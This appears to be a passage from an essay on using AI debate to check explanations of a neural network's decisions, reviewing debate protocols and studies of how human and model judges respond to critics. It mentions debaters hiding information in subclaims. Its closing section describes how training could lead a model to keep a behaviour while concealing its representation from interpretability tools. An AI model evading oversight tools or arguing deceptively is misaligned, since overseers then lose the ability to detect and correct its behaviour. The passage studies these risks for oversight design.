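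A chain of necessary steps does much worse. For the earlier five-step explanation of a refused loan, ρ is 5, because if exactly one step is wrong, each step has only a 20% chance of being the wrong one, but the explanation is certain to fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest Alice a minimum of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d measures the number of rounds. When ρ equals the number of subclaims, as here, the training signal is roughly as weak as if Bob challenged steps at random. Stability therefore favours explanations that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, like the separate symbols in FAX, over long paths through an attribution graph. If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim.

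Each round must also have few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each additional one. A unit with 20 important inputs would require far too many subclaims unless Alice could group the inputs. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure it uses to construct him needs the right answers, so nobody could run it, and he would have to come from training instead. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so a dishonest Alice may still win particular debates.

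### Whether the guarantee covers activations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to claims that have a checkable proof, where the checker may consult human judgement, which counts as correct by definition. They do not discuss activations, but "Removing this direction reversed the refusal in 18 of 20 applications" fits easily, since the judge can rerun the network. "This direction means low-income district" fits only if people can reliably judge whether the label suits particular inputs. They may manage this for districts, but probably not for an unnamed codebook entry.

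The protocol also gives Bob no way to supply a missing symbol. Alice chooses how to split the claim, and Bob can only assign probabilities to her subclaims. If one of them is "these features account for the whole decision", Bob can give it a low probability and the explanation rightly fails. But he cannot say that the missing feature is the district. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the argument and counterargument of the original debate game, and they would like future protocols to combine the two approaches. Other open problems they name are the systematic errors of human judges and the possibility that debaters hide information in the subclaims, much as Merlin does with his code of sea and sky patches.

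### What judges do with an objection

A correct objection helps only if the judge takes it into account. The experiments on judges all used debates in words. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that training debaters to win raised judge accuracy by four percentage points. But much of debate's advantage over a consultant, a model that argues without an opponent, disappeared when the judge read two one-sided cases together. In that setting, hearing both sides seems to have helped more than the debaters' replies to each other. This matters for extracted symbols because an opponent needs to reply to expose a bad one.

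*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at when an objection helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could read the whole problem and solution, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal. The comparison condition had no critic.

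The score in the next table averages how well the judge identified correct solutions and wrong ones. The last two columns give the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution itself, judging by its written reasoning.

| Debater / judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
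| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The small changes in the last two rows are not significant, and the gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if both the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge treats the critic's statement as a claim to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge alone, and the judge mostly summarised what it had been told. The experiment tested only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so it cannot show which matters more.

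Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap for the first pair in the table, so the benefit there came from independent criticism and not just from more text. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. If this holds for claims about a network, one good objection and the means to test it would be a better use of effort than a longer exchange.

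### Judges who already have an opinion

People may have stronger feelings about why a loan was refused than about the solution to a logic puzzle. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. The judges could ask questions. Across 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

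Debate was particularly good at preserving correct opinions. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates changed a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues also tested language models as judges, assigning them the role of a person with mainstream or sceptical views. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, which suggested that models might replace human judges.

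A newer study makes that look doubtful. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

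Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate partly reflects the group's low initial accuracy, which was well below the 50% expected from guessing. When several people judged the same debate separately and the researchers weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not raise accuracy further.

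Model judges without assigned beliefs began with far higher accuracy, probably because they already knew many of the facts. Debate then helped some and harmed others:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. When Carro and colleagues instructed judge models to hold false beliefs, debate corrected some of them but made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. The researchers caution that these judges may just have been following the instruction. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief.

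### From text to activations

If that suggestion is right, debates about activations might go well, since hardly any judge has a prior opinion about a numbered direction such as 4,017. But once someone names the direction "low-income district", a judge who already suspects the bank of discrimination may accept the label too easily, and one who trusts the bank may dismiss it. Leaving the symbol unnamed avoids this bias, but then the judge can't use knowledge of the world to assess it.

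The larger difference is that Elasky and colleagues' better judges could check claims themselves, by tracing through a program or testing a rule on the puzzle in front of them. A judge who reads that a direction is active cannot verify this by reasoning alone. Without access to the network, it has to treat the critic's objection as testimony, as the judges did in the two pairs where debate had no effect. The gains of 14 to 16 points are therefore not a sensible forecast for debates about symbols. The conditions behind those gains are more likely to carry over, and they are another reason to let the judge order runs of the network.

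A direct experiment would not be very expensive. Researchers could take features with known meanings, swap some of the labels, remove others, and have a debater explain the network's decisions using the remaining labels. They could then measure how often judges accept a false explanation with and without an opponent, and with and without the right to order tests.

### Training on the debates

In the 2020 proposal, each debater looks inside a copy of itself, and training on debate results changes the weights that all the copies share. The network they argue about therefore changes during training, whereas it stayed fixed in the cases discussed so far.

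Suppose debaters lose whenever an opponent finds a certain feature active in them. Training will favour weight changes that make this happen less often. The model might stop doing whatever the feature represented, as the designers want, or it might keep doing it but represent it in a form that the tools no longer pick up. Both changes earn the same reward, so the designers cannot tell from the debate results alone which has happened. Symbols that were accurate before training could become mislabelled or incomplete because debaters had used them successfully.

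The strength of this pressure in practice is unknown, but it presumably depends on how much of the training reward comes from claims about activations. Designers can remove the pressure on the network under discussion by freezing it, as Irving and colleagues froze the judge in their pixel experiment. This suits the bank's model, which doesn't need to learn from debates about itself. For a system that has to keep learning, designers could keep some of their tools out of training and use them only to check whether the symbols still mean what they did. But debaters would then get no practice using those tools against each other.
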